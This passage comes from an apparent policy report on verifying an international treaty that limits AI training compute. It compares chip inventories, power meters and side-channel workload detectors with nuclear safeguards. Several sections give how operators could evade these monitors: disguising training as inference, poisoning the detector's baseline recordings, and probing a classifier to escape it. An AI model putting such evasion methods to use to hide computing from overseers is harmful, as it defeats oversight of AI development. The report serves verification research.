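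Good records would have to come from the manufacturers. Outside estimates are much too rough, because most of the 90 percent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Chips can also spend weeks or months with server assemblers or in storage before anyone switches them on, so inspectors would need to track them during that time. But there are few manufacturers to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need.

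### Old chips and gaming cards

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a hidden stock will outlast any treaty. Chips age much faster. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial. If hidden chips developed faults at the rate that chip faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training, about 6 percent would develop a fault each year, and their owner would have trouble getting replacements. If a treaty controlled new production, old secret stocks would probably matter less over time.

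If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, an old chip becomes more useful for forbidden training each year that it still runs. Companies retire chips when newer ones do the same work with less electricity, but a government with a secret project might not care about the electricity bill. Baker's suggestion of storing chips until they are obsolete, instead of destroying them under supervision, is therefore risky unless the treaty also slows progress in algorithms.

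The inventory would probably leave out gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips from their analysis, and Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI accelerators from five designers. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has very roughly a sixth of the H100's speed in the arithmetic common in training. In theory, about 2,000 of them could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days. In practice, the job would take more cards, because they have less memory than H100s and slow connections to one another.

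Nuclear safeguards also have exemptions. A state with a comprehensive agreement can ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material, but no more than 1 kg of plutonium in total, an eighth of a significant quantity. Gaming cards have no such ceiling, and shops sell millions of them. A treaty with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could probably exempt them all, because a run of that size would need about 200,000 cards. If the threshold were 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, inspectors would at least have to watch for bulk purchases.

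### Chips that can report their location

Inspectors could check far more chips if they did not have to visit them. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, and chips could help keep it up to date.

The usual way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip no more than 150 km away. In optical fiber, where light is slower, the limit is about 100 km. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it in another device.

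So far, the main purpose of location checks on AI chips has been to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed making them mandatory for exported AI chips. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore such features. That same month, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips had back doors. In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional location software, which would be available first for its Blackwell chips. The software times messages to NVIDIA's servers to show roughly which country a chip is in. At the end of 2025, no US law required location checks on chips.

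Knowing which country a chip is in helps against smugglers, but a treaty violator may only need to move chips from a declared data center to a secret one across town. A move of 20 km adds just 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip through fiber. To detect this, the verifier would need a server inside or next to the declared data center, and the chips and network equipment would have to respond with very steady timing.

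A location check also works only if the chip is switched on and connected. If a chip stops responding, it may be broken, unplugged or stolen, and an inspector has to visit to find out which.

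## Can a sensor measure how much computing was done?

An inventory of chips shows how much computing a site could do, but not how much it has done. To measure that, a verifier would need an instrument that detects computing as directly as a radiation detector detects plutonium. A power meter is the obvious candidate because every operation uses electricity, but in experiments in 2026, a power meter on its own gave only a very rough estimate.

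### Why inspectors can leave a radiation detector alone

Uranium-235 decays at a fixed rate of about 80,000 atoms per second in each gram, according to Ensslin's *The Origin of Neutron Radiation*, a chapter of a Los Alamos National Laboratory manual. More than half of these decays produce a gamma ray with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Other isotopes emit gamma rays at other energies, so a detector that sorts gamma rays by energy can identify which isotope emitted them.

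Some isotopes also split spontaneously and emit neutrons. A gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,031 neutrons a second. *Update of the nuclear data for the neutron emissions for actinides* (Simakov, Verpelli and Otsuka, 2015) gives this rate with an uncertainty of about 2 percent. Weapon-grade plutonium is roughly 6 percent plutonium-240, so 8 kg of it, one significant quantity, emits about 500,000 neutrons a second. The owner can melt the metal, dissolve it or grind it to powder without changing the rate at which its atoms split. The rate falls by about 0.01 percent a year as the plutonium-240 decays.

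A detector can monitor a sealed container for months with no inspector present because the verifier knows in advance what the count should be. If the count falls below that, someone has moved or shielded the material, or the detector has a fault.

Inspectors also need to know the mix of isotopes to convert a neutron count into grams of plutonium, because most of the neutrons come from plutonium-240, whose share varies. The same count could come from 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium or from less than 2 kg of the plutonium in used power-reactor fuel. Inspectors determine the mix by measuring gamma rays. Chemical form also affects the count, because radiation from plutonium knocks extra neutrons out of light elements such as oxygen. Detectors can separate these from fission neutrons, which register in groups, typically within about 60 millionths of a second of one another.

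With these corrections, the measurements are quite accurate. The IAEA's target values list an error of 1.1 percent for a can of plutonium oxide measured by its neutrons. The error is about 2 to 7 percent when gamma detectors measure the enrichment of low enriched uranium (its share of uranium-235), and 11 percent for plutonium spread through a waste drum or a glove box, the sealed cabinet in which staff handle it.

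Radiation detectors can also miss uranium, since gamma rays at 186 keV do not travel far through dense material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) treats uranium metal just 3 mm thick as infinitely thick for this measurement, because almost no gamma rays from deeper inside get out. The detector therefore measures the enrichment of the outer layer, not the total amount of uranium. A centimeter of lead around the uranium would let through only about one in a million of these gamma rays.

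Neutrons penetrate much farther, but highly enriched uranium emits very few of them. At the rates Simakov and colleagues give, a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 93 percent would emit fewer than 30 neutrons a second from spontaneous fission, compared with half a million from the plutonium. To measure such uranium, the IAEA places it next to a neutron source and counts the neutrons from the fissions the source causes. This works well for uranium that the owner presents for inspection, but is much less useful for finding hidden uranium.

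### From watts to operations

A chip draws some power when idle and more when it computes, and the increase depends partly on settings the operator chooses. Unlike nuclear material, it has no natural emission rate that inspectors can look up in a table.

An early proposal was to measure a chip's power over time and multiply it by the chip's energy efficiency, the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described this method and warned that the efficiency would be hard to infer. For example, raising a chip's clock speed increases its operations per second proportionally but increases its power by a larger proportion. One of the paper's suggestions was to assume that the operator wants as many operations per second as possible. That is reasonable for a company serving customers, but a treaty can't rely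 on it if the operator may be cheating.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much a verifier could conclude without that assumption. They asked only about the amount of computing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses an electrical signal for the separate task of recognizing the type of work. The model for the amount is:

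*power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead*

Overhead is the power that a chip draws regardless of how much it computes, such as leakage through its transistors and the power for cooling. The energy per operation comes from transistors switching on and off, and it depends on four things:

- **Number format.** Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Fewer bits usually mean less switching.
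- **Values.** Some numbers make more transistors switch than others do.
- **Memory.** Fetching numbers from distant memory takes more energy than reusing numbers already close to the arithmetic circuits.
- **Voltage.** The energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage, which usually rises with the clock speed.

A power meter outside the chip does not measure how much energy each operation uses. Suppose it reads 280 watts and the verifier knows that 80 watts are overhead, which leaves 200 watts for computing. If each operation took 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the chip performed 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. If each took 2 picojoules, it performed half as many. A more accurate meter would not help, because the energy per operation would still be unknown.

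A plutonium inspector has a similar problem, because the number of neutrons emitted per gram depends on the mix of isotopes. But the inspector can determine that mix by measuring gamma rays. The mix in a sealed container also stays almost the same between visits, whereas a chip's energy per operation can change many times a second.

### The share of capacity that stays unexplained

Kimpson and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty as a single number, β (beta). It is the largest amount of undeclared computing consistent with the power record, divided by the most computing the machine could do in the same period. If β is 0, the record rules out any undeclared work. If β is 0.25, the machine could have used a quarter of its capacity for undeclared work without contradicting the record.

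To calculate β, the verifier starts with the operator's declaration of how much work the machine did and works out the most energy that this work could have needed. A reading above that limit is suspicious, while a reading below it raises no alarm. The energy part of β is:

*β<sub>energy</sub> = h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) ÷ r<sub>extra</sub> + U ÷ (r<sub>extra</sub> × C)*

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the operator declares to be in use. *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and *r*<sub>extra</sub> is the lowest plausible energy per undeclared operation. *U* is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and *C* is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period.

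For example, suppose the operator declares half the machine in use, the verifier knows the energy per operation only to within 20 percent either way, and both ignore overhead. If the typical energy per operation is 1 unit, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and the same lower limit applies to undeclared work:

*0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) ÷ 0.8 = 0.25*

The declared work might have used anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 units of energy for each unit of the machine's capacity. If the meter shows 0.6, the verifier cannot tell whether the declared work used all of it or left up to 0.2 units for undeclared work. At 0.8 units per operation, 0.2 units would be enough for undeclared work to use a quarter of the machine's capacity.

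Undeclared work must also fit in the capacity that declared work leaves free, so β is the smaller of the energy limit and this capacity limit. In the example, half the machine is free, so the energy limit applies. β would be greatest if declared work used two-thirds of the machine, leaving the other third unexplained. If declared work used the whole machine, β would be zero.

Recording for longer does not reduce β, the unexplained share of capacity. Random errors in the meter average out over time, but uncertainty about the energy per operation remains, like the error from a badly calibrated scale in a plutonium plant. The number of unexplained operations therefore grows with every day of recording.

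The formula also assumes that the declared work ran. A power meter cannot confirm this, so the verifier would need another check, such as running the work again.

### Measurements on the NVIDIA A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the quantities in the formula on the A100, NVIDIA's AI chip before the H100. They had it multiply matrices, the main arithmetic in AI models, in 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a 25-fold difference. Number format changed the energy by a factor of about 13.5, input values by a factor of nearly 2, and memory use by about 4 percent.

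For their main estimate, they assumed that the verifier can confirm the number format of the declared work. With 16-bit numbers, the range narrowed to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The overhead was uncertain by about 41 watts, partly because a chip that has just finished heavy work draws more power than a cold one. They put the lowest energy for an additional operation at 0.51 picojoules. The worst case came when the declared work took up 42 percent of capacity. The overhead contributes 0.26, so the formula gives:

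*0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16*

The power record could not rule out undeclared computing equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, and the A100's published speed for 8-bit operations is twice as high. If the undeclared work also used 16-bit numbers, the figure would be 66 percent (β = 0.66).

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit because it combines the least favorable value of every unknown, and a real chip may never reach all of them at once. To find out how much of the uncertainty is real, the researchers compared runs that had the same declared work and nearly the same total energy. One run did additional computing equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, yet its energy was within the other run's normal variation. For a verifier with only a power meter and the declared number format,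 the true worst case on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

Even 0.41 of capacity is a very large uncertainty, compared with an error of about 1 percent for a can of plutonium oxide. The earlier calculations of training time assumed that chips run at 40 percent of full speed, so 0.41 of capacity is about as many operations as a chip would perform in an ordinary training run. The comparison with training is loose because the additional work in the experiment was test arithmetic, not model training.

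An operator could also come close to the worst case under ordinary conditions. Declared training at 40 percent of full speed is close to the 42 percent at which β peaks. However, a chip that reaches only 40 percent of its published speed may still be busy the whole time, so it may have less room for other work than the formula allows. When Kimpson and colleagues replaced the published speeds with the speeds they measured, the upper limit fell from 1.16 to 0.91.

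Other simplifications made β look smaller than it would be in a data center. The researchers could not control the chip's clock, so their range for the energy per operation leaves out most of the effect of voltage. From general device physics, they estimate that voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. They also read the energy from a counter inside the chip. A verifier would want a separate meter on the power supply, which would also measure power-conversion losses and some of the energy used for cooling.

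The experiments covered one chip model and mostly one chip at a time. In a data center, thousands of chips share power and cooling equipment, and the operator decides how to divide the work among them. Nobody has yet worked out the formula for a whole site.

### What the verifier would need besides a power meter

More information makes β smaller. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the worst case for a verifier who gains one advantage after another. Each row in the table assumes the verifier also has the advantages in the rows above it.

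| What the verifier knows or assumes | Where it comes from | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | The operator declares it and the verifier confirms it with a separate check | 1.16 |
| The chip's clock speed and memory use | The chip, the data center or an outside sensor, but no method is ready | No estimate |
| The energy the declared work needs | The operator hands over the work and the verifier runs it on similar chips | 0.34 |
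| A higher minimum energy for undeclared work | The verifier assumes that this work resembles AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for overhead | The verifier assumes that the chip is in use throughout, so it is never cold | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work removes most of the doubt about how much energy it used, but only if the verifier's chips behave like the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2 to 3 percent of those on the first. The figure of 0.34 allows for a slightly larger difference between the two sides' chips. With chips from a different manufacturer, the researchers estimate β could be about 0.54. The operator would also have to give the verifier the program and its data, which may be trade secrets.

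The verifier would first need to know the clock speed. The same work takes a different amount of energy at a different clock speed and voltage, so re-execution leaves β at about 1 if the clock speed is unknown. The researchers suggest three sources for it. The chip could send a trustworthy report of its clock speed, the data center could lock the clocks at an agreed speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions. They say no verifier can use any of the three today.

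The antenna is the closest match to nuclear practice. A circuit radiates at the frequency at which it switches, so an antenna could pick up a chip's clock frequency, and the verifier could look up the corresponding voltage for that type of chip. These values would help convert a power measurement into a number of operations, much as gamma-ray measurements help inspectors convert a neutron count into grams of nuclear material. Researchers have already measured magnetic emissions from the power circuits of graphics chips, but reading the clock of a chip whose operator does not want to cooperate would be harder.

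The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about undeclared work, not from a better sensor. The researchers ran part of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, and found that each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the previous minimum. If undeclared work needs that much energy too, the same unexplained energy could power only about a fifth as many operations. But the verifier has not seen the undeclared work, and the researchers caution that other useful computing might need less energy. The 0.34 result is therefore a better guide to what measurement could achieve, though it depends on a way to observe the clock that does not yet exist.

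Assuming that undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers would lower the 0.34 to 0.23, but this assumption has a similar problem. The researchers argue that nobody could train a leading model from scratch with the A100's 8-bit whole-number arithmetic. However, the 8-bit training mentioned earlier uses a format for fractional numbers that newer chips such as the H100 support, so the assumption is less safe for the chips a treaty would mainly cover.

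Measuring overhead better is a more practical goal. Overhead accounts for about 70 percent of the uncertainty that remains when β is 0.059. If a trusted instrument at the site measured overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.030, provided the other assumptions held.

Whether that is good enough depends on the treaty's threshold. Suppose the A100 results applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At a β of 0.34, the unexplained computing could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 34 days. At 0.059 it would take about 196 days, and at 0.030 slightly more than a year. A power meter with all this additional information could therefore help enforce a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. For a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, these times would be about 8 hours, 2 days and 4 days. To keep a year's unexplained computing at this site below 10<sup>24</sup>,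 the verifier would need a β of about 0.0003, a hundred times smaller than the best figure.

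## Can a sensor tell forbidden computing from permitted computing?

A power meter gives only a loose upper limit on how much undeclared computing a site could have done. A verifier would also want to know what kind of computing it was, since a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict training and allow inference. In experiments in 2026, sensors reliably detected undisguised training and often detected disguised training, but it is harder to tell whether the training is forbidden.

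### One number separates fuel from weapons material

The closest nuclear parallel is a uranium enrichment plant. Its centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium hexafluoride gas, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material. In 2022, Iran was running IR-6 centrifuges at three plants, enriching uranium to up to 5 percent at one, 20 percent at another and 60 percent at the third, according to Israel Hayom (2022). An inspector who only counted centrifuges could not have told these enrichment levels apart.

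The enrichment level separates permitted from forbidden enrichment, and the IAEA can measure it continuously. In 2016, the agency installed its first online enrichment monitor at Natanz to check that Iran kept to the 3.67 percent limit in its nuclear deal. Until then, inspectors had relied on samples, and the IAEA says the results could take three weeks or longer, mostly because the samples had to be shipped to Austria.

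The monitor is attached to a pipe that carries the gas. As *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* explains, it can sit outside the halls that hold the centrifuges. A detector counts the 186 keV gamma rays from uranium-235, while other sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the gas. In simplified form, the calculation is:

*enrichment = constant × gamma-ray count × temperature ÷ pressure*

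The gamma-ray count shows how much uranium-235 is in the pipe, and the pressure and temperature show how much uranium there is in total. If a plant switched from 5 percent to 90 percent enrichment at the same pressure and temperature, the count would rise 18-fold.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the monitor on gas at five enrichment levels, from natural uranium at 0.71 percent to weapons-grade uranium at 93.7 percent. The same constant worked for all five, according to *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe*. A similar monitor from Los Alamos normally had an error below 1 percent of the measured value, according to *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*. At 5 percent enrichment, that is an error of less than 0.05 percentage points.

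The monitor can't distinguish the gas from uranium that gradually builds up on the inside of the pipe, because both emit the same gamma rays. Analysts have to estimate the deposits' contribution and subtract it. PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) describes a successor, now in testing, that measures the gas and the deposits separately.

The limit on enrichment is partly a political choice. A plant that enriches natural uranium to 5 percent, only for reactor fuel, has already done about two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. But once states agree on a limit, a sensor can check it directly, because the treaty limits the same physical property that makes uranium usable in a weapon.

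### What training looks like from outside

No equivalent number is known for a chip's workload. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) considered several candidates, including the number format, since some people believe that training needs more bits per number than inference. They judged this difference too unreliable because developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers.

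The model's weights were a more promising candidate. Training changes them repeatedly, so a verifier could look for those changes in the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart rated this idea moderately feasible and thought it could be ready in less than three years. It would require a trusted instrument with access to the memory, whereas a sensor outside the chip can only record the physical effects of training.

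Those effects come from a cycle with three parts:

- **Forward pass.** The model processes a batch of data and makes predictions.
- **Backward pass.** The chip calculates how each weight contributed to the errors. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.
- **Optimizer update.** The chip uses these results to adjust the weights.

Inference needs only the forward pass. The optimizer update is the easiest part of training to recognize because it mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's power briefly dips.

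In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate, exchange results and start again together, typically about once a second. Power use falls by roughly 30 percent during each exchange, which gives the whole site a regular rhythm. Inference usually has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps regrouping them.

Unlike the radiation from uranium-235, these patterns can change if the operator rewrites the program.

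### Recognizing training on a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how well a sensor can recognize training on one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They clamped a current probe around the cables that power the chip and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 open language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

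They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on models not among its examples. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time, because 510 of the recordings were of training.

The sensor could be fairly simple. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, about the upper limit of human hearing, and the results barely changed when the researchers kept only one in every 256 measurements.

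Still, 97 percent accuracy is too low for a verifier to act on a single recording. If the verifier checked each of 100,000 chips once, about 3,000 results would be wrong. The experiment also used only one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, and no one has yet shown that the classifier would work on other chips.

### A detector that learns only declared work

A classifier needs examples of forbidden work and may miss forbidden work that differs from them. In November 2026, Kimpson published a test of the opposite approach, also on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle). It raised an alarm when the current no longer resembled any of these.

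Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings. Those from the day of the main test included 192 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The recording cut four episodes short, and the monitor caught all the other 188. For 47 of these, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Among episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

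The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. The monitor raised none during those 29 minutes of inference, but the period was so short that the true false alarm rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

Even one false alarm per monitor every 8.8 hours would add up to about 11,000 an hour at a site with a monitor on each of 100,000 chips. The verifier could respond by investigating only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, as they would during a large training run. But false alarms might also come in groups. A detector that Kimpson fitted to a few minutes of inference from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Recording the declared work over several days largely solved this.

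The recordings of declared work are also the easiest way to undermine the method. If inspectors forget to record one declared workload, the mistake is usually obvious. For example, a monitor with no recordings of an idle chip was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

A corrupt recording is more dangerous because the monitor can fail without anyone noticing. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors record the declared work, the detector may accept training as normal. In one test, when training made up about 5 percent of the recordings Kimpson used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the hardest hidden run entirely and raised no alarms on declared work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but left them out of the detector's examples, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

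A nuclear instrument's self-diagnosis would not reveal this kind of failure, because the sensor and its electronics would be working properly. Inspectors would need to ensure that the operator could not run anything else during the recordings. They would also need to run known training periodically and check that it set off the alarm. Kimpson warns that ordinary training is too easy a test, since a monitor can detect it and still miss training that more closely resembles declared work.

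Arms control has a similar problem. Inspectors could verify a nuclear warhead by comparing its radiation with that of a reference warhead, but they would first have to establish that the reference was genuine.

### One meter for a whole site

A single meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install and protect than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea in a simulation. The detector looks for the regular rhythm of a large training run and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. Astronomers use the same technique to search for faint gravitational waves.

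When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the detector caught at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Two readings a second were enough, as long as each reading averaged the power over no more than half a second.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period produces about three false alarms a day at each site. The researchers cut the rate to about 0.1 percent per day by combining the evidence from many periods.

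These figures help fill a gap that Ansari pointed out in April 2026, when no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. But they come from a model of a data center, not from measurements. The model's training runs follow published data. The researchers designed its inference workload themselves and have not checked it against real power records.

Real sites might also have other periodic loads. Some inference jobs process large batches of data in a steady cycle, and scientific programs can too. Kimpson and colleagues found a slow rhythm on an A100 that came from the chip's own power management. A verifier could list such sources for each site, but only with access to its hardware.

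### Readings from inside the chip

Instead of outside sensors, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. They tested a much wider range of hardware than the studies with outside sensors, with 1,404 runs on nine chip models and servers of up to eight chips.

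One classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It was also more than 99 percent accurate on chip models that were not in its training data, provided nobody had disguised the work. This suggests that a verifier would not need to build a new classifier for every chip.

The drawback is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent the operator from forging them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that assumption by using an outside probe, but inspectors would need physical access to install it and would probably have to monitor it on site.

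Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training can never be fully disguised as inference, because the backward pass makes it use about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. However, a verifier can use this ratio only if it knows how much text the chip processed, and an outside sensor does not measure that.

### How much does disguise help?

All four studies also tested training that the researchers had tried to disguise. The table shows how each detector did against the hardest disguise. For the figures in the third column, the two classifiers had learned from other disguises but not from that one.

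| Sensor | Without disguise | Hardest disguise tested | With further measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe, classifier with examples of training | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | 48–88% detected | At least 98% with an additional rule |
| Current probe, detector with only declared work | 100% detected | At least 99.9% detected | None tested |
| Readings from inside the chip | 98.2% sorted correctly | 43–87% detected | 100% once the classifier had examples of the disguise |
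| Simulated meter for a whole site | At least 96% detected | As low as 27% detected in five minutes | At least 87% detected over a day |

The 99.9 percent result is less impressive than it looks, because Kimpson did not test the disguise that worked best in the two classifier studies or adapt any of the hidden training to the detector.

The classifiers did much better against disguises they had been trained on. Before training on any disguises, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught the hardest one only 30–74 percent of the time without the additional rule, and Rahman and Tajdari's missed at least one completely. A real verifier could not count on having examples to train on. When Rahman and Tajdari let the evading side study the inner workings of an earlier classifier, it escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. A verifier would therefore want to keep its detector secret, but states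 may be reluctant to accept accusations based on an instrument they cannot examine.

Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The method that worked best against the simulated site meter needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result, although they measured this only on a very small model.

This disguise requires 93 percent more computing, which matters more for large training runs than for small ones. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it would lengthen a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP from 29 days to about 56, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP from about 7 hours to 13. In the simulation, the site meter detected 75 percent of runs with this disguise within 6 hours and 87 percent within 24, so a short run would have a fair chance of finishing undetected. Longer monitoring would not catch every run, because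 in about one run in eight the evidence did not build up at all.

### Training is not the same as forbidden training

Even if a sensor could recognize training without error and showed that 10,000 chips had spent 20 days on it, the verifier would not know what they had trained. Training a weather model, a customer service chatbot and a model for breaking into computer networks would all involve forward passes, backward passes and weight updates.

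Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier's lack of access to a company's models and data as an advantage, because it can protect the company's privacy. But it also means that the classifier can't determine whether a model is dangerous, so it could not be used to enforce either of Baker's example rules, which concern a model's hacking ability and safety measures for autonomous weapons. Nor can a sensor establish that training produced anything useful. In one of Kimpson's tests, the program calculated every update and then discarded it, and the monitor flagged this run just as reliably as real training.

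With a limit on FLOP, the verifier doesn't have to judge what a model can do, but does have to know how large each run is. If a treaty allows small training runs, their rhythm will also appear in the site's power use. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would find these runs, and that telling them apart from a forbidden run would require estimating the amount of computing from energy use. With a power meter alone, that estimate is very rough.

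An enrichment monitor has a much easier task. If it measures 60 percent at a plant with a 5 percent limit, the agency does not need to know what the operator plans to do with the uranium.

### Companies train models all the time

Frontier developers do a great deal of training, which makes it harder to judge whether a given training run is permitted. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports, that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of roughly 60 to 40.

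Only a small part of research computing goes into the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. They estimated 12.3 percent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent for its competitor MiniMax, using slightly later spending figures. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models, artificial training data and other research.

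If Anthropic's final training runs took the same share of research spending as OpenAI's, they would account for about 6 percent of its total computing spending. Their share of FLOP could differ because experiments often leave chips idle. Even so, a sensor at such a company would detect training almost constantly, and most of it would come from experiments.

Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Other uses include training and running systems that choose which advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves these systems out of its figures for frontier AI.

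### Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from inference. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts, known as rollouts, is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning as inference-heavy.

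Detectors that rely on the training cycle could miss training in which updates are infrequent or run on separate chips. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's study contained at least one complete optimizer update. But if a model spent ten minutes producing attempts before each update, nearly every five-second recording would show only inference. If some chips produced the attempts and others handled the updates, a sensor on the first group would record no updates.

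Rollouts differ from ordinary inference in some ways. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the training software starts them in large batches, while an ordinary service has to respond whenever users send requests. Rollouts also repeat tasks from the same collection. The model's weights change throughout training, whereas an ordinary service usually keeps the same weights for a long time.

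The change in weights is probably the most useful clue. If the chips that produce attempts repeatedly receive new weights, a verifier might detect the transfers on the network or the changes in memory. The timing of the work would be weaker evidence, because a company might also process a large batch of documents with a finished model.

The amount of inference is likely to keep growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure what the chips could do, not how companies used them, but they suggest that more and more computing, including part of training, will produce sensor readings that look like inference.

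### Listing what is permitted

A treaty could avoid some of these problems by listing permitted work. The operator would have to declare every workload, and running anything else would break the rules, whether or not it was training. Kimpson argues for this approach because unusual behavior is hard to recognize when the range of normal behavior is unlimited.

The verifier would then check whether the chip's activity matches the declaration, which is easier than judging whether the activity is dangerous. Kimpson's detector already works this way. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, while the classifier ignored the work. These alarms would be correct under a treaty with a list, but false under one that forbids only training.

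Like a broken seal at a nuclear store, an alarm would give inspectors a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

The verifier would also have to check that the operator has described the work accurately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining re-execution with rules that honest work should satisfy. For example, any model used for large-scale inference would need a declared training history. Copies of a model saved during training would have to improve at about the rate researchers expect from the amount of computing used. Some of these tests apply only to training, so they would not help verify inference or scientific programs.

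A list in the treaty could also count reinforcement learning rollouts as part of the training run, even though the chips are doing inference. The operator would have to declare where the model's answers go, and the verifier would need a way to check that they do not end up in an undeclared training run.

This method would suit a data center that runs a few models for customers. It would be much harder to use at a research site, where staff may start new experiments every day. Kimpson tested only one small model and did not measure how the effort would grow with a longer list. Cloud companies have a further difficulty because they run programs for many customers. Scher and Thiergart warn that one organization could be coordinating work that appears to come from several customers.

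States could reduce the burden by separating data centers for inference from research sites. The inference centers would have a short list of permitted programs and simple sensors, while the research sites would face closer checks. For a company that divided its computing spending as Anthropic did in 2025, the short list would cover about 40 percent of that spending. For the other 60 percent, inspectors would have to examine programs, data and results, including trade secrets.

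## Can monitors check the work without learning secrets?

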